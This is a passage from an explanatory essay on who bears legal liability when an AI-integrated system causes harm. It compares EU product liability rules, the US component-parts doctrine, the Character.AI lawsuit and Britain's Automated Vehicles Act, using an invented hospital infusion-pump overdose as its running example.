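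If a component is defective and makes the product containing it defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's manufacturer. The maker has a defence if it can prove that the fault lay in the design of the larger product or in instructions from that product's manufacturer. A supplier like that of Ariane 5's guidance unit, which shut down exactly as its specification required, would have a good chance of succeeding with this defence.

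Manufacturers can usually also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive largely removes this defence for digital products. Manufacturers can't use it if the defect came from software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. A manufacturer therefore can't excuse stale data by showing that the data were correct on the day of sale.

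Certificates and manuals give a supplier limited protection in such a case. Courts must take safety requirements into account, but certification is not on the directive's list of exemptions. Compliance with legal requirements exempts a manufacturer only if it caused the defect. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so listing every assumption of use in a manual does not protect a supplier against an injured person's claim. Courts must also consider how a product will be affected by other products that people can be expected to connect to it, which comes close to requiring manufacturers to think about the whole system.

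The rules on evidence help the injured person too. If a claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

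### The infusion pump in a European court

Suppose the invented hospital is in the European Union and first used its system in January 2027, and the patient with weak kidneys suffers lasting injury from the overdose.

| Possible defendant | Argument for liability | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | It built a system for its own use and put it into service | It only connected products that others had made |
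| Pump's manufacturer | People expect a pump to reject a dangerous rate | The pump delivered the rate it received |
| Gate's developers | Their software let a dangerous rate through | The hospital wanted one limit for every patient |
| Agent's maker | The agent used a rate without checking its date | The hospital chose the database |
| Database company | Its outdated rate made the system dangerous | It supplied information, which is not a product |

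The hospital seems to be the easiest party to sue. Under the directive, anyone who develops or produces a product for their own use is a manufacturer, and publicly funded services are not exempt. But a court would have to decide whether connecting an agent, a gate and a pump creates a new product. If the court decides it doesn't, the patient could still sue the hospital for negligence under national law, but would usually have to prove that somebody there was careless.

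The database is harder to classify because the exclusion of information can't extend to every stream of data. Traffic data are information too, yet the European Union counts their continuous supply as a related service. A database that the agent consults for each patient resembles the traffic service, while a list of rates that the hospital downloads once a month looks more like an e-book.

Even if the database is a related service, the hospital is mainly responsible for it, because the manufacturer of the whole product is liable for components within its control. It is less certain whether the patient could also sue the database company. The directive's definitions list providers of related services separately from manufacturers of components, but the article on who is liable lists only manufacturers. A court could decide either way on whether the company "manufactures" its service.

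The dates could also affect which directive applies. If the manufacturer sold the pump in 2020, the previous directive would govern a claim about the pump, while the new one would govern a claim about the assembled system.

A third party's act, such as the nurse pressing start, would not reduce what a liable company owes the patient, but the patient's own negligence could. If several companies are liable, the patient can demand the full amount from any of them. For example, if the hospital and the agent's maker are both liable for €500,000 in damage, the hospital might have to pay all of it and then try to recover a share from the maker. If the maker has gone bankrupt, the hospital bears the loss and the patient is still paid.

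### The component-parts doctrine in the United States

American law protects suppliers of sound components more strongly. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Supreme Court of Tennessee considered an accident at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu supplied the presses, each with a "light curtain", a row of infrared beams that stopped the line if anything interrupted them. Another company, Orii, drew up the layout to the factory's specifications. A robot that removed finished parts stood inside the beams of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off.

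McArthur Davis reached between the dead posts to remove a piece of scrap. A colleague restarted the line from the main control panel, and the press crushed Davis's hand. Davis lost three fingers and half of his thumb. The press had come with a working safety device, but the design of the line made the device unusable.

Davis settled with Orii, and a federal court ruled for Komatsu. On appeal, the federal judges asked the Tennessee court whether state law protected makers of components. It answered that it did, and adopted section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars. It left the application to Komatsu to the federal courts. Under section 5, a component's seller is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

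1. The component is itself defective, and its defect causes the harm.
2. The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The Tennessee court reported that every court faced with the question had adopted the doctrine. California's jury instruction, given in Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, draws on the same section.

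The doctrine exists mainly because suppliers would otherwise have to check the designs of everyone who bought from them. A maker of presses, for example, would need experts in every kind of factory line. The official comments on section 5 call it "unjust and inefficient" to hold the supplier of a sound part liable for someone else's bad design.

According to the same comments, substantial participation includes designing a component specially for the finished product, helping to change the product to fit the component, and playing a large part in choosing the component. Building to the buyer's specifications doesn't count, nor does providing technical advice or services alone.

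In the hospital's case, the pump's manufacturer would probably not be liable, but the agent's maker could be if its engineers had redesigned the hospital's drug-ordering procedure around the agent. This gives suppliers a reason not to study how a hospital will use their agents. A company that does so is more likely to notice the missing date, but also more likely to be liable if it misses something else. The protection for ordinary advice reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

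The database company might again argue that it sells information, not a product. American courts have sometimes treated aeronautical charts as products. But in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two readers needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the guide as a product. A list of infusion rates resembles both the charts and the guide in some ways.

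### Google and Character.AI

A Florida case tested whether the doctrine could apply to a company that contributed to another company's AI product. Character Technologies, founded by two former Google engineers, runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk with AI characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became deeply attached to characters in the app and died by suicide in 2024.

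In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as a component maker. At this stage the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and decided only whether they could support a claim.

The court found that Google's alleged involvement, if proved, could amount to substantial participation. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without the processors Google supplied through its cloud service. Under the court's reasoning, Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had already published.

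This reasoning goes further than some earlier cases, including one the court cited, in which designing car seats together with the carmaker was not enough participation. The ruling doesn't treat renting out processors as participation by itself, because the case also included allegations about Google's technology and its close relationship with the start-up. If renting out processors were enough, most AI products would have a cloud company among their component makers.

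The court also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. A claim that the hospital's agent was badly designed because it ignored dates would fit this reasoning better than a claim that the number 18 was wrong.

Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed with the ruling and had not designed or managed any part of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No jury weighed the evidence, and a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed a settlement with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement was "in principle" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed the case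 and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early attempt to dismiss it. It doesn't establish that Google was liable, and other courts don't have to follow it.

### Naming the responsible party in advance

Lawmakers can avoid some of these disputes by deciding who is responsible before a system goes into use. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent to do the job. A public register records its name, so an injured cyclist would not have to work out which supplier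 to ask.

The government can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation if, for example, the vehicle commits a traffic offence or no longer meets the test for self-driving. The entity could not keep the authorisation by showing that a supplier's map caused the problem.

For journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, the government can also license an operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. In a power cut like San Francisco's, the operator would be responsible if remote staff responded too late, and the self-driving entity would be responsible for a design that needed so many confirmations. Waymo would presumably fill both roles, but if two companies held them, they might argue over whose duty covered a particular failure.

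The Act also limits what anyone can expect of a person in the driving seat. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if nobody has to watch the road in case they need to intervene, so Uber's test car in Tempe would not have qualified. If the vehicle asks the person to take over, it must give them enough time and remain safe if they don't respond. The second part of the Act, *Criminal Liability for Vehicle Use*, exempts that person from criminal liability for how the vehicle drives itself, with some exceptions.

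Victims don't depend on the entity for compensation. The law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that insurers will meet claims from other road users under an Act of 2018, and that the government can order the regulated companies to provide redress. The scheme is not yet fully working because it still needs further regulations, and the government is aiming for 2027, according to Carrilho's September 2026 summary for Net Zero Compare.

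The National Health Service in England divides responsibility for health software between its makers, who follow the clinical-safety standard DCB0129, and the organisations that use it, which follow DCB0160. As issued in 2018, each standard requires a hazard log, a safety case and a named clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. The maker passes its findings to the hospital, which must then consider its own staff, equipment and procedures.

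If the invented hospital were in England and had bought its agent, the maker's log might list "the drug database is out of date" as a hazard for the hospital to control, and the hospital would have to record how it did so. If the hospital had assembled the software itself, it would have to do the maker's job as well as its own. Dividing the work this way suits hazards that depend on the ward, and it gives two people a reason to ask about the database. But a hazard can go unmanaged if each side thinks the other is controlling it, and the standards don't determine who pays the patient.

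The British vehicle scheme is better at ensuring that someone is responsible for the whole system, because the entity's duty covers how the vehicle behaves rather than a list of parts. The scheme is easier to apply to a car, which leaves the factory as a recognisable product, than to a hospital ward, where staff connect new equipment every month.

### The argument over the integrator

The argument for holding the integrator, here the hospital, responsible is that it chose to connect the parts and knows how they are used together. Only the hospital knows that its gate has a single limit, that its agent trusts the database, and that some of its patients have weak kidneys. If it has to pay for accidents, it has a reason to look for hazards in the combination, demand better information and refuse unsuitable parts. Each hospital has to study only its own system, whereas a database company with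 1,000 hospitals as customers would have to study 1,000 different ones.

Integrators reply that they can see how the parts connect but not what happens inside them. A hospital, for example, can't inspect a closed language model and may not learn that the supplier changed it overnight. It also has little power to negotiate with a large AI company. The survey by Staufer and colleagues found that even developers of agents have limited control over interactions with outside tools. If the hospital has to pay for faults it could not have found, it can do little in response except use fewer services.

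In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "responsibility gap", where nobody can be held responsible for a dangerous outcome, from a "liability gap", where it is hard to assign the legal consequences. They note that in assisted systems, people assume a human operator will close both gaps, although an operator can't deal with every hazard. In the hospital, that operator would be the nurse.

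A supplier's large number of customers is a reason to hold it responsible for its errors, even though the same number is used in its defense. If the database contains a wrong rate, the company could correct it once, while 1,000 hospitals would each have to find it. It makes sense for the integrator to answer for hazards that come from how it combined the parts, and for the supplier to answer for errors and unannounced changes in what it supplies. By that division, both would answer for the overdose, because the company failed to update a rate and the hospital used undated rates with no second check.

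It is still reasonable to hold the integrator responsible to the patient, provided that the integrator can recover money from its suppliers, because a patient is less able than a hospital to investigate a database. The EU directive takes roughly this approach. The manufacturer of the whole product is liable for defective components, and the component makers can also be liable. The directive is weaker on external services that supply only information, because the hospital may have to pay for harm they cause without having a clear claim against the companies that provide them.

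### What contracts can shift

A contract can close part of that gap. The hospital could require the database company to update a rate within two days of any change, announce format changes, and reimburse the hospital for claims that the company's errors cause. It could also require the company to carry insurance in case the company can't pay for those claims itself.

Suppliers use contracts to shift costs back to their customers. Suppose the database company's contract with the hospital limits damages to one year's fees, or €20,000. If the hospital pays the patient €500,000 and the limit is valid, the hospital can recover at most €20,000 from the company, even if the outdated rate was entirely the company's fault.

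The EU directive allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose software it uses. This protects young companies from ruin, but leaves the manufacturer with the whole cost of the software company's mistakes.

None of these terms reduces what the patient can claim, because under the directive a contract cannot limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person. Contracts also have limited effect on duties under the AI Act. Article 25 allows for contracts that allocate the obligations differently when a company puts its name on another's high-risk system. It does not mention such contracts for organisations that substantially modify a system or give it a high-risk purpose, so the hospital could not count on using a contract to hand back the provider's role.

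Terms about information, such as a requirement to date every rate, may do more for the next patient than terms about money.
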